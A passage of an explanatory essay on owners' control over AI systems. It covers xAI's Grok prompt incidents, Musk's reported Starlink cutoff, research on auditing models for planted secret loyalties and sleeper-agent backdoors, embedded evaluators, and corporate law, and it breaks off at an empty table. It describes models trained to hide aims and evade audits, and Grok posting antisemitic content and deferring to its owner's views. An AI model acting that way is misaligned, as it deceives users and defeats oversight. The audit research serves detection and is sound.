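The next change, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, was much easier to notice. Someone edited the prompt of the reply bot on X, and for several hours the bot answered unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a largely unsupported claim that Musk had amplified. A user who asked why business software is hard to replace might get a reply about attacks on farmers.

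xAI called the edit an "unauthorized modification" and said someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes. VentureBeat reproduced the company's statement, which made three promises. xAI would publish its prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and its history. It would add checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review, and a team would monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It restored the old prompt but named nobody, and heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* noted that it did not explain how the person had obtained such access.

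These promises failed their first serious test less than two months later. On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that the company added a line to Grok's published prompt that weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were well substantiated. Grok then posted antisemitic remarks, invoked Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", the name of a video-game character. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) described a post in which Grok accused an apparently unrelated X user of celebrating children's deaths in a flood.

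xAI blamed a software update made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, which it said had accidentally brought back old instructions. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and another told it to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI then froze the bot's account on X, though people could still use Grok privately, as KEYT reported. The company apologised, deleted the old code and published the new prompt.

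xAI blamed the update rather than a person. The missing check was probably a test of Grok's behaviour before the update's release. If the promised monitoring team was already working, it took most of a day to stop the posts.

Publishing the prompts was not enough either. The independent programmer Simon Willison searched their public history on GitHub and found no trace of the instruction about offending people. xAI updated the files by hand, so they did not always match the prompts Grok was using.

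Grok 4, which xAI released that same week, had another fault: when asked for its view on a controversial subject, it sometimes searched for Musk's opinion before answering. Willison publicised this behaviour, according to Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon's Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025). xAI's explanation, which Willison (2025) reproduced, was that the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and so looked for its maker's. By 15 July, about a week after the release, xAI had added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk or the company.

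If that explanation is right, nobody had asked for the searches, there was no edit for a colleague to reject, and only tests of the finished model could have caught the problem.

| Episode | What outsiders could see | What rests on xAI's word |
|---|---|---|
| February: critical sources | The instruction itself | One employee added it without asking, and Musk was not involved |
| May: South Africa | Hours of off-topic replies | The edit was unauthorised, and someone got round the review |
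| July: antisemitic posts | The posts, and the "politically incorrect" line that xAI published shortly before them | Old instructions returned by accident and caused the posts |
| July: Musk's views | The searches | Why the model made them |

xAI's explanations all spare Musk, who controls the company, but that does not make them false. A chief executive who wanted a particular answer would hardly choose an edit as clumsy as the one in May. xAI could settle most of the doubt by showing an outside investigator its record of who changed what. It evidently kept some record, since it could time the May edit almost to the minute.

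### Whether the promises held in 2026

For several months xAI was more open about its system prompts than most of its rivals. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) listed the prompts xAI had published for Grok's website, the bot on X and other products. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their most advanced systems. Anthropic published and logged the prompts for its Claude apps, but not for the service other companies use to build on Claude.

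xAI's publishing then appears to have lapsed. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an automated tracker's page, showed at the end of May 2026 that the last change to xAI's files was six months old. In April Willison had called Anthropic the only major AI lab that published the prompts for its chat products. The tracker may have missed something, and an unchanged prompt needs no new entry, but half a year without a single edit would be surprising for a product that had needed so many corrections. The contents page of xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), from August, lists no section on the system prompt.

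It is harder to tell whether xAI still requires a second person to approve each edit. The company's June 2026 framework lists insider threats among the dangers it guards against and limits staff access by role, but its sections on safeguards and security do not mention a second approval or a duty to publish prompts (xAI, 2026). The company may have such a rule internally, but outsiders cannot check.

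The European Union's code of practice for AI companies is a partial substitute. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to include the system prompt in a report on each model. A regulator can then question them about the prompt, but a report written at release would not show later edits.

Grok also kept producing offensive posts. In March 2026 X was urgently investigating racist replies that Grok had written at users' request, according to the OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026). In August Grok made false accusations against Musk and called for an assassination. Grok's explanation was prompt injection, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026). Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that a model will read, so that it follows them instead of the company's.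 A chatbot's account of its own malfunction is unreliable, and without an up-to-date public prompt, outsiders could not rule out a mistake in xAI's instructions. Neither episode is evidence that an employee tampered with anything.

xAI was also quiet about changes elsewhere. Its machine-written encyclopedia, Grokipedia, appeared to have stopped updating articles on 24 April without any announcement, DiResta and Robertson (2026) found in August.

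The most serious later dispute is over how managers handled warnings. Around the end of 2025, people used Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent. Masnick and Bode recount that Musk joined in the trend by asking for a picture of himself in a bikini, and replied "perfect" when he got it. He later said that people who misused Grok to make illegal images would "suffer consequences". New Mexico has since sued Musk personally, along with xAI, X and SpaceX, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026). The state alleges that they ignored warnings from staff. If the state proves this, it will show that monitoring caught the problem but the people in charge failed to act.

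### Musk's decisions about Starlink

Ukraine's army has relied on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, since soon after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Starlink is not an AI system, but its owner reportedly took the service away from people who were depending on it, and the owner of an AI company could do the same with a model.

In July 2025, a Reuters investigation carried by Insurance Journal (2025) described an order that Musk gave in late September 2022. Three people familiar with the order said he told a senior engineer, Michael Nicolls, to cut Starlink coverage in areas including Kherson, which Ukraine was trying to retake. "We have to do this," Nicolls told colleagues, according to one of the three. Staff then deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Surveillance drones lost their connection, and long-range artillery units struggled to aim.

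The evidence for the outage is strong. Two named people who were in southern Ukraine at the time described losing the signal, one for several hours and the other for several days. Three insiders say Musk ordered the outage, which is fairly good evidence, but all three are anonymous.

The order's effect on the fighting is less certain. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces blamed the blackout when Ukrainian troops failed to surround a Russian position at Beryslav, but an encirclement can fail for many reasons. Ukraine later retook both Beryslav and the city of Kherson, so the order may have delayed the advance but did not stop it.

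SpaceX called the report "inaccurate" without identifying an error. Musk did not respond to Reuters, but he had written on X in March 2025, "We would never do such a thing." Reuters could not establish his reason. The three insiders believed he feared that a Ukrainian advance would provoke Russia into using nuclear weapons, a danger that some senior US officials also took seriously.

A separate dispute concerned Crimea, the peninsula Russia seized in 2014. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk originally said that Ukrainian officials begged him to turn the satellites back on, as quoted by Snopes (2023). Musk replied that SpaceX "did not deactivate anything", according to Fortune (2023). He said that there had been no coverage there to cut, and that Ukraine had asked him to extend it to the port of Sevastopol, evidently to attack the Russian fleet. He said he refused because SpaceX would have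 been "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". Isaacson later conceded that his account was flawed.

By Musk's own account, he decided whether Ukraine could use Starlink for a major naval attack. He disputes only that he switched anything off. His refusal left Ukraine's existing coverage unchanged, while the Kherson order reportedly removed coverage that soldiers were using.

Musk can be defended on both decisions. A company may reasonably refuse to take part in an attack, and his fear of nuclear war was not eccentric. But he was already talking to senior officials in Joe Biden's administration, who had intelligence about Russia and answered to an elected president. When the Kherson outage began, Ukrainian officials called the Pentagon in a panic, and their contacts there could explain little. The soldiers who lost their connection could not tell whether the cause was a fault, Russian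 sabotage or a decision in California. The order did not become public for almost three years.

### Breaking the rules and making them

The employee whom Babuschkin blamed had access to Grok's prompt but apparently no permission to make that change. Musk has both the access and the authority to make such changes. Days after the antisemitic posts, he wrote that he had spent "several hours" trying to fix Grok's answers through the system prompt, Maginative reported. An engineer who did that without asking would have broken company rules, but for Musk it was ordinary management. He may well have been trying to make Grok less offensive.

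After the May episode, a user asked Grok whether Musk was the rogue employee. Grok replied that he "wouldn't need to sneak around like some intern". Grok had no inside knowledge, but it was correct that Musk wouldn't need to act in secret.

At SpaceX, too, Musk was entitled to give engineers orders. It is less clear whether he was entitled to cut Starlink service, because that could depend on agreements with Ukraine and with the governments that had donated terminals. The terms of those agreements in September 2022 are not public.

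The safeguards xAI promised in May 2025 were mainly suited to stopping employees. A second-approval rule works best when the software refuses to publish an edit until another person has accepted it. Such a rule might have stopped the February instruction, but a review is of little use if one person can bypass it, as happened with the May edit. In an emergency, one employee should be able to restore the previous prompt immediately, but any new instruction should still need two people.

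A change log records who made each edit, when, and the previous text. If the people who can edit the prompt cannot also edit the log, it makes anonymous changes difficult, though it does not prevent bad ones. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders find mistakes that insiders missed. This works only if the software publishes every instruction automatically, as Willison recommended after finding the gap in July.

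Each of these safeguards is much weaker against an owner, because the second person who must approve a change works for him. The Starlink order passed through several people, any of whom could have refused, but according to Reuters they carried it out. An engineer can still resign or talk to a journalist, but that takes courage, and the company can hire a replacement. SpaceX's board could not easily have restrained Musk either, because he held most of the shareholder votes.

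An owner can also decide who reads the change log, at least until a court orders the company to hand it over. He can stop publishing prompts, since xAI's promise to publish them was voluntary. Even if the company published every prompt in full, the prompts would not reveal a preference it had trained into the model.

Some cases fall between an employee acting alone and an owner giving orders. Babuschkin said the employee who made the February change thought it "would help". Perhaps that person was guessing what Musk would like, much as Grok 4 later searched for his opinions. If so, Musk would not have had to ask for the change, and a second approver who made the same guess might not have stopped it.

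Checks on an owner have to come from people he cannot dismiss. Lori Garver, a former deputy head of NASA, told Reuters that the US government needed "contractual assurances" that Musk would not cut off its services. During a quarrel with Trump in 2025, Musk had threatened to retire a spacecraft that NASA uses to carry astronauts, then withdrew the threat. The Pentagon signed a contract for Starlink in Ukraine in mid-2023, but its terms are secret. Poland, which paid for about half of Ukraine's terminals, uses several satellite systems itself so that it can switch if one fails.

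A ministry or hospital that relied on a chatbot could take similar precautions. Its contract could require notice before the company changed the system prompt, give it the right to inspect the change log, and set a penalty for withdrawing the service without warning. The ministry or hospital could also keep a rival's model ready. That would be easier than replacing Starlink, which an industry analyst told Reuters in 2025 had no substitute. Ordinary users of Grok on X have no such contract and depend on someone like Walls or Willison to notice a change less obvious than the one in May.

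## Whether outsiders can detect an AI system built to serve one person

Users caught some of Grok's faults because anyone who obtains a system prompt can read it. A secret loyalty learned in training leaves no text to read. Training adjusts billions of weights, and no single weight represents the loyalty or identifies the person it serves.

Auditors can look for signs in the model's behaviour, but it may behave normally until a particular situation arises. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, describes a 2024 experiment with "sleeper agent" models, which wrote normal code when told the year was 2023 but inserted security flaws when told it was 2024. An auditor who never mentioned 2024 would have found nothing wrong. Simple attempts to train the behaviour away failed and led the models to hide their reasoning.

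Those models responded to a fixed trigger, but a secret loyalty could affect a model's behavior in many ways. A model loyal to a chief executive might play down evidence against him in one conversation and recommend his ally for a job in another. An auditor would have to guess whom the model serves, and when and how it helps them.

### Anthropic's 2025 experiment

Researchers study this problem by giving a model a hidden aim and asking others to find it. They usually train an existing model on material that demonstrates or describes the aim, then train it not to admit the aim when asked.

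Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model's aim was to please the automated grader that scores answers during training, even when the grader's preferences were silly. For example, its training data included invented documents saying that graders liked recipes with chocolate, and the model added chocolate to dishes where it did not belong. Four teams then tried to discover the model's aim without being told what it was.

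The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, failed. FAI points out that most outside auditors have only the fourth team's level of access.

The successful teams searched the training data for suspicious themes and tried to provoke the model into revealing itself. They also used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into patterns a person can interpret. One technique in the experiment was to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, because a model trained to keep a secret in its own replies may reveal it when writing as someone else. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that direct questions did not work under realistic conditions.

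Access mattered because the aim had left traces that a customer could not see. The training data included the documents that taught the aim, so a team that searched well could find it almost spelled out. With the weights, a team could run the model without the company's usual restrictions and examine its internal activity. The fourth team saw only the model's answers, in which unwanted chocolate looks like an ordinary mistake. But only one team worked without this access, so skill or luck may explain part of the difference.

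### Stronger tests in 2026

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026) ran a larger test on 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, including a secret loyalty. An AI investigator examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary conversation and in 58.0% with its best tool, which had a second AI model write many different pieces of text for the audited model to continue outside the usual chat format. Tools also differed in what they helped the investigator find. With transcripts from an automated auditor, it spotted excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37, down from 60.

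AuditBench complicates the lesson of the 2025 experiment. Tools for inspecting a model's internals helped less than the best prompting tools, and one reduced the success rate to 22.3%. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents describing their behaviour. It helped much less with models trained on examples, and hardly at all if those models had also had the tougher training against confessing. Marks's model was trained on documents too, so his teams may have had one of the easier cases. AuditBench's tools did not include a search of the training data, so its results do not weaken the case for giving auditors that data.

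The success rates also overstate the investigator's ability. It was not penalised for nine wrong guesses, whereas an auditor who wrongly accused a company nine times would lose credibility. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the rates do not measure how often the investigator would raise a false alarm about a model without one. On the other hand, the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might do better.

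Lamerton and Roger came closest to testing loyalty to one person. They trained three fairly small models to favour a particular politician. If a user held extreme views that would help the politician, the model encouraged the user to act on them. Otherwise, it behaved normally. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations designed to activate it, and in at most 1% of conversations about a different politician.

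Lamerton and Roger then ran five fixed tests on each model, giving the auditor different amounts of information.

| What the auditor knew | Highest detection rate for any test and model |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden aims | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The situation that activates this loyalty | 0% |
| The politician it favours | 17% |

After the researchers checked the results by hand, the fixed tests produced no false alarms about the untrained versions of the models. An automated auditor that held longer conversations could reliably tell loyal models from normal ones only when it knew both the politician and the situation. Even then, the smallest normal model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations, compared with 40% for its loyal version. Someone who already suspects a particular politician could therefore wrongly conclude that a normal model is loyal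 to that politician. Repeating the test with other politicians' names reduces this risk, because a normal model should treat them all alike.

Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model read 100 random conversations from each set of data and rate how worrying they were. When one conversation in eight was planted, five of the seven with the highest rating were planted. When one in 32 was planted, only one of the three with the highest rating was. The first sample should have contained about 12 planted conversations, so the model also missed many of them. Still, one correct warning may be enough to start an investigation. Very few conversations received the highest rating, so these results are limited, and a careful attacker might write training data that looks harmless.

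Auditors could also test a model for loyalty to one suspect at a time. Lamerton and Roger used 20 conversations for each combination of a person and a situation, so 20 suspects and 50 situations would take 20,000 conversations. They consider a broad search prohibitively expensive. A search limited to the people most likely to want such a model, such as the company's leaders, its largest investors and a head of state, would take far fewer conversations, but it would still fail if the auditors did not think of the right situation.

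### How a real insider would differ

The researchers who planted these aims wanted the tests to be fair. They knew what the auditors should find, gave them the model with the planted aim and, in 2025, let three teams search the real training data. A chief executive or senior engineer hiding a loyalty could delete the revealing documents, give auditors a clean copy of the model or find out their planned tests. As Davidson warned, staff who can read the tests can train a model to pass them. An insider at a frontier company would also have much more computing power than Lamerton and Roger had. The pair expect that better training data could make a loyalty more reliable than the one they planted.

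An insider would face some difficulties that researchers do not. Colleagues might notice unexplained data or an unscheduled training run. A loyalty that appears only in rare circumstances is hard to find but also less useful to the insider. To help someone seize power, a model would probably have to act on that loyalty in many different situations, and each would give auditors another chance to detect it.

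No one has publicly identified a secret loyalty in a frontier model. This is only mildly reassuring, because the tests outsiders can run often miss secret loyalties that researchers have planted.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, which tests models for deception, warns that by then a misaligned model in internal use could have tampered with its successor.

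In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "employee-like access". Altman then promised the same for OpenAI. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR employees received company equipment, workspace in Anthropic's offices and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November.

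| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and how the company assesses them | Internal tools and information, with access close to an employee's |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions | Selected unreleased models, relevant training data and monitoring records |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward | Samples of the model from different stages of the run, and monitoring records |
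| Transluce, at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and manipulation | A handful of models with their written reasoning, and selected internal tests |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Training problems that show up in a model's internal activity | The internals of models |

Most of the OpenAI details in the table come from the company's announcement, which *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's work looked like a contract job because its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers.

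The companies choose the evaluators and agree on the terms with them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of such an arrangement. OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team and decides whether to grant requests for more access during the six-week pilot. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI pays for the computing. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

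Donations fund METR, which raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. AI companies also give it access to models and free use of them. Anthropic, by contrast, pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, and wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. Accenture may be too large to depend on one client, but it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has its own reasons to want customers to trust the technology.

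OpenAI's pilot falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

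Under one of Apollo's conditions, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Assessors can ask to speak to more people, but this rule would be a particular problem for anyone investigating a secret loyalty, because an engineer who suspected the chief executive of tampering with a model would have good reason to stay silent.

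Apollo is looking for models that work against their developers' intentions. A model whose loyalty was planted by the company's leaders would be doing what they intended, so Apollo could miss it. Apollo might still notice something odd in the training data, but none of the published plans includes a test of whether a model favours the people who run the company.

### What the companies can remove or delay

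Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. It can, however, require METR to remove some information. The first important test came three weeks after the October announcement, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The report disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

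METR could still state its main conclusions and describe, at least in outline, what was missing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR was therefore willing and able to contradict Anthropic in public. But readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust and could not tell whether another expert would have drawn the same conclusion from the evidence.

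OpenAI can ask its assessors to redact confidential information and to delay publication, but it may not ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Being able to describe such restrictions is valuable because readers could not otherwise tell an unexplained gap in a report from a clean result.

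Transluce accepted a stricter limit and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction is serious because an insider could use an internal model to pass a loyalty on to later models. However, Transluce will give its complete findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, the most useful recipient because it can stop a release.

### Whom the evaluators answer to

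Evaluators also become gatekeepers, because lawmakers and the public depend on them to learn what happens inside the companies. NPR reported that METR's November findings alarmed people in the field and that some called for new regulation. This is evidence that METR influenced the debate, but not that it changed how Anthropic trained or released a model. An evaluator that is careless or too friendly with the companies could just as easily reassure people who ought to worry.

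No single forum in Bovens's sense can question METR and impose consequences on the public's behalf. Its donors can stop giving, other researchers can criticise its methods, and the companies it audits can end its access, which gives them more immediate power over METR than anyone else has. METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and says it discloses conflicts it cannot remove, but it adopted these rules itself.

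*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR might have to withdraw if it followed the independence rules for accountants. That is a fair concern, although the people able to test frontier models often know the people who build them. METR's willingness to publish an awkward finding is also evidence that these ties have not silenced it. Gyges's other objection, that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it, is harder to answer.

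### The comparison with bank examiners

When Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, he cited the banking industry, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The arrangements look similar, but a bank examiner's authority comes from law. Section 481 of title 12 of the US Code lets federal examiners inspect all the affairs of a national bank and question its officers under oath. A bank that dislikes their report cannot send them away. Regulators can also order a bank to stop unsafe practices and, in serious cases, remove the people responsible.

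METR has none of these powers. If it found a secret loyalty, it could warn Anthropic's managers and publish the unredacted parts of its findings, but it could not order the company to withdraw the model. If the loyalty served one of those managers, METR would have to hope that the directors, the trustees or the government acted on the warning.

Bank examiners also depend on money from the industry they inspect, since national banks pay fees that fund their federal regulator. An examiner can still be independent of a particular bank because the bank must pay whether or not it likes the findings. Pooled funding, which Anthropic says it would prefer, could give AI evaluators similar protection if companies had to contribute and could not choose who received the money.

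METR's arrangement has one advantage over bank examination, where reports are normally confidential. METR can publish its conclusions and tell readers when a company has removed something important.

Examiners may not use the legal powers they have. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's review found that its supervisors had not fully understood the bank's weaknesses or done enough to make it fix the ones they identified. Government examiners could also have a conflict of interest when they look for secret loyalties. FAI points out that the federal bodies able to test frontier models all belong to the executive branch, which has little incentive to look for a model that favours the president or his officials.

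FAI proposes that Congress create an evaluator outside the president's control, perhaps within Congress's own auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The law would have to give the evaluator a right to see the weights and training data, not just what a company or agency chose to show it. Otherwise it could face the same problem the GAO had with the FBI in the 1970s, when it saw too little to be sure of its findings.

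## Laws that attach duties to influence and not to a title

An evaluator may find evidence that someone has gained improper control of an AI system, but it cannot punish that person. A court can, but only under a rule that covers them. Most rules cover people with titles, such as directors and ministers, but a few cover people because of their influence. British company law has such a rule for outsiders who instruct a board, Delaware law has one for powerful shareholders, and the US Constitution has one for people who exercise major government powers.

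### Britain's shadow directors

Under section 251 of the *Companies Act 2006*, a shadow director is a person on whose "directions or instructions" a company's directors are "accustomed to act". The person needs no shares, contract or job at the company. Witney traces the definition to a 1917 Act, although the name came later.

Parliament exempted professional advice because otherwise a solicitor whose advice the board always followed could count as a shadow director. The current version of the section, in *Part 10 A company's directors*, also exempts people carrying out functions that legislation gives them, and ministers giving guidance or advice as ministers. It has no general exemption for a minister's unpaid advisers or for foreign government officials.

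The leading case is *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Deverell*, reported in 2001. The government wanted to ban two men from running companies after a travel business collapsed. Neither was formally one of its directors, but the Court of Appeal found that both were shadow directors. Lord Justice Morritt explained that the law's purpose is to identify people with "real influence" in a company's affairs. That influence need not cover everything the company does, and the directors may still think for themselves. Advice can also count as an instruction, unless it falls under the exemption for professional advice.

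*Ultraframe v Fielding*, a High Court case from 2005, added that the person must influence a governing majority of the board. Someone bringing a claim today would therefore have to prove four things:

1. The person gave directions or instructions, however politely they were worded.
2. Enough directors followed them to control the board's decisions.
3. This happened regularly over a period, not once or twice.
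4. The directors acted on the instructions and had not already decided to do the same thing.

Imagine a fund that has lent £500 million to a British AI company but owns none of its shares. Over two years, the fund's chairman makes 12 requests of the board, including that it delay a model, give a foreign ministry early access and replace the head of safety. The seven directors agree to 11 of them, usually within a day and with little discussion.

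The pattern and the speed would help a claimant, as would a director's message saying that the board had no choice. The fund would reply that it was protecting its loan. This is a serious defence, because the judge in *Ultraframe* accepted that a creditor may look after its own interests without becoming a shadow director. The defence would be stronger for a request to cut spending than for one about early access, which has little to do with repayment. The one refusal would help the fund but would not settle the case, since directors can be accustomed to following someone without doing so every time.

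If the claimant won, the chairman would owe the company the general duties of a director, so far as they can apply to a shadow director. He would have to avoid conflicts of interest, for example. If the company became insolvent, a court might also make him contribute to its debts.

But he would owe these duties to the company, so the decision to sue him would normally belong to the board that had been following his instructions. A shareholder could ask a court for permission to sue on the company's behalf, and a liquidator could act if the company collapsed. A member of the public harmed by the AI model could not use the rule.

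Parent companies also have an exemption, so a parent does not take on a director's general duties merely because its subsidiary's board follows its instructions. Google DeepMind's British company is a subsidiary, so Google can direct it without becoming a shadow director for this purpose. The exemption covers only companies and similar bodies, so an individual who personally gave the same instructions could not rely on it.

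### Controlling shareholders in Delaware

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies. Delaware judges normally accept business decisions made by honest, informed directors. They examine deals between a company and its controlling shareholder much more closely, and traditionally the shareholder may have to prove that both the price and the process were fair.

A shareholder with more than half the votes is a controller. Until 2025, someone with fewer votes could also be one if a judge found, from the facts of the case, that they controlled the company in practice or the particular deal.

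The best-known example is Elon Musk's pay at Tesla. In January 2018, Tesla's board approved a plan worth up to $55.8 billion to Musk if the company created about $600 billion in shareholder value (Sherman and Neely, 2025, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Recission of Musk's 2018 Equity Award*). A shareholder sued, and in January 2024 Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick found that Musk had what Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Restores Musk's Tesla Compensation* describes as "transaction-specific control".

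Musk had only about 22% of the votes. McCormick also considered his importance to Tesla as chief executive, his close ties to the directors who were supposed to bargain with him, and his influence over the timing and terms of the negotiations. He therefore had to prove that the pay was fair, and he failed. She cancelled the plan and kept to that decision after Tesla's other shareholders approved it a second time.

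In December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's pay without ruling that he had lacked control. According to Mondaq's *Delaware Corporate Law at an Inflection Point*, the judges saw three ways to reverse McCormick: reject her finding of control and the fairness test that followed from it, accept the second shareholder vote as approval, or decide that cancelling the pay was the wrong remedy. They chose the last because they had "varying views on liability". Cancellation would have left Musk unpaid for work he had already done. The court awarded $1 in damages to the shareholder who had sued, according to Bell, Kristy and Grasso in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Rescission*.

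The Supreme Court therefore neither endorsed nor overturned the finding that a man with 22% of the votes controlled the deal. The finding matters less for new cases, because Delaware's legislature had changed the definition in March 2025. Holland & Knight (2025) describe the new statute, Senate Bill 21, as an attempt to stop companies from leaving the state. A person is now a controlling shareholder only if they have one of the following:

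- a majority of the votes
- the right to choose directors who make up a majority of the board
- at least one-third of the votes and authority over management, if together these give them power equal to a majority shareholder's

| Person or body | Position | Controlling shareholder under the 2025 definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Founder with Mark Zuckerberg's votes | About 61% of the votes | Yes |
| OpenAI Foundation | Appoints the company's directors | Yes |
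| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of seven directors | Probably, because four is a majority |
| Chief executive with 35% of the votes | Runs the company | Only if their power equals a majority shareholder's |
| Musk at Tesla in 2018 | About 22% of the votes, and ran the company | No |
| Microsoft at OpenAI | About 23% of the shares, with no right to choose directors | No |
| The imagined fund | A large loan and no shares | No |

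The last three rows include the people whose power depends most on personal ties, money or technology. The 2025 statute does not cover them, no matter how often the board follows their wishes. It would not cover Sheikh Tahnoon's fund either, and the fund's small stakes probably also fall outside foreign-investment review.

The statute also made it easier for a real controller to avoid the fairness test. Most deals are exempt if either a properly informed committee of disinterested directors or the disinterested shareholders approve them. If a deal meets the conditions, a court cannot award damages against the directors and officers for breach of duty, according to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026).

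Thomas Rutledge, a shareholder in Clearway Energy, challenged the statute in a lawsuit over a $117 million purchase involving Clearway's controlling shareholder. He argued that the legislature had unlawfully limited the Court of Chancery's powers and wiped out existing claims. Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* reports that the court rejected both arguments on 27 February 2026. The new rules therefore apply even to older deals, except where someone had sued by 17 February 2025.

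A fixed threshold is defensible because an investor with 20% of a company can now know in advance that it is not a controller, whereas the older test could take a full trial to apply. A rule based on influence alone might also penalize an investor for giving good advice. However, under a fixed threshold, a person can stay below one-third and still dominate a board through friendship or dependence.

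Even the older test would have been of limited use against someone who controlled an AI model. It covers transactions in which the controller has a personal interest, such as a pay package or a sale of assets. A founder who pushes the company to release an unsafe model is usually not buying or selling anything, so there is no price to assess for fairness.

### When a government adviser becomes an officer

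The Appointments Clause of the US Constitution requires Senate approval for principal federal officers, including any officer who answers only to the president. Congress can let the president, a court or the head of a department appoint lesser officers without Senate approval. Courts treat someone as an officer if they hold a continuing position established by law and exercise significant authority under federal law. The clause does not apply to ordinary employees or people who only give advice.

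Musk tested this boundary in 2025. On his first day back in office, Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which cut spending and staff across the government. Musk became its public face. Like Sacks, he was a special government employee, and the Senate never voted on his appointment.

In February 2025 a White House official, Joshua Fisher, told a court in a sworn statement that Musk had "no actual or formal authority to make government decisions himself". Fisher said Musk was a senior adviser, not DOGE's administrator, and could only advise Trump and pass on Trump's instructions.

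Musk's statements support both sides. During the closure of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), he wrote, "We spent the weekend feeding USAID into the woodchipper." But he also said he had asked Trump several times whether he was sure, and that Trump had said yes. By that account, Trump made the decision, though Musk may have proposed it and carried it out.

Fourteen states sued in Washington, and a group of nonprofits brought a similar case there. USAID workers sued in Maryland.

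| When | Court | What happened |
|---|---|---|
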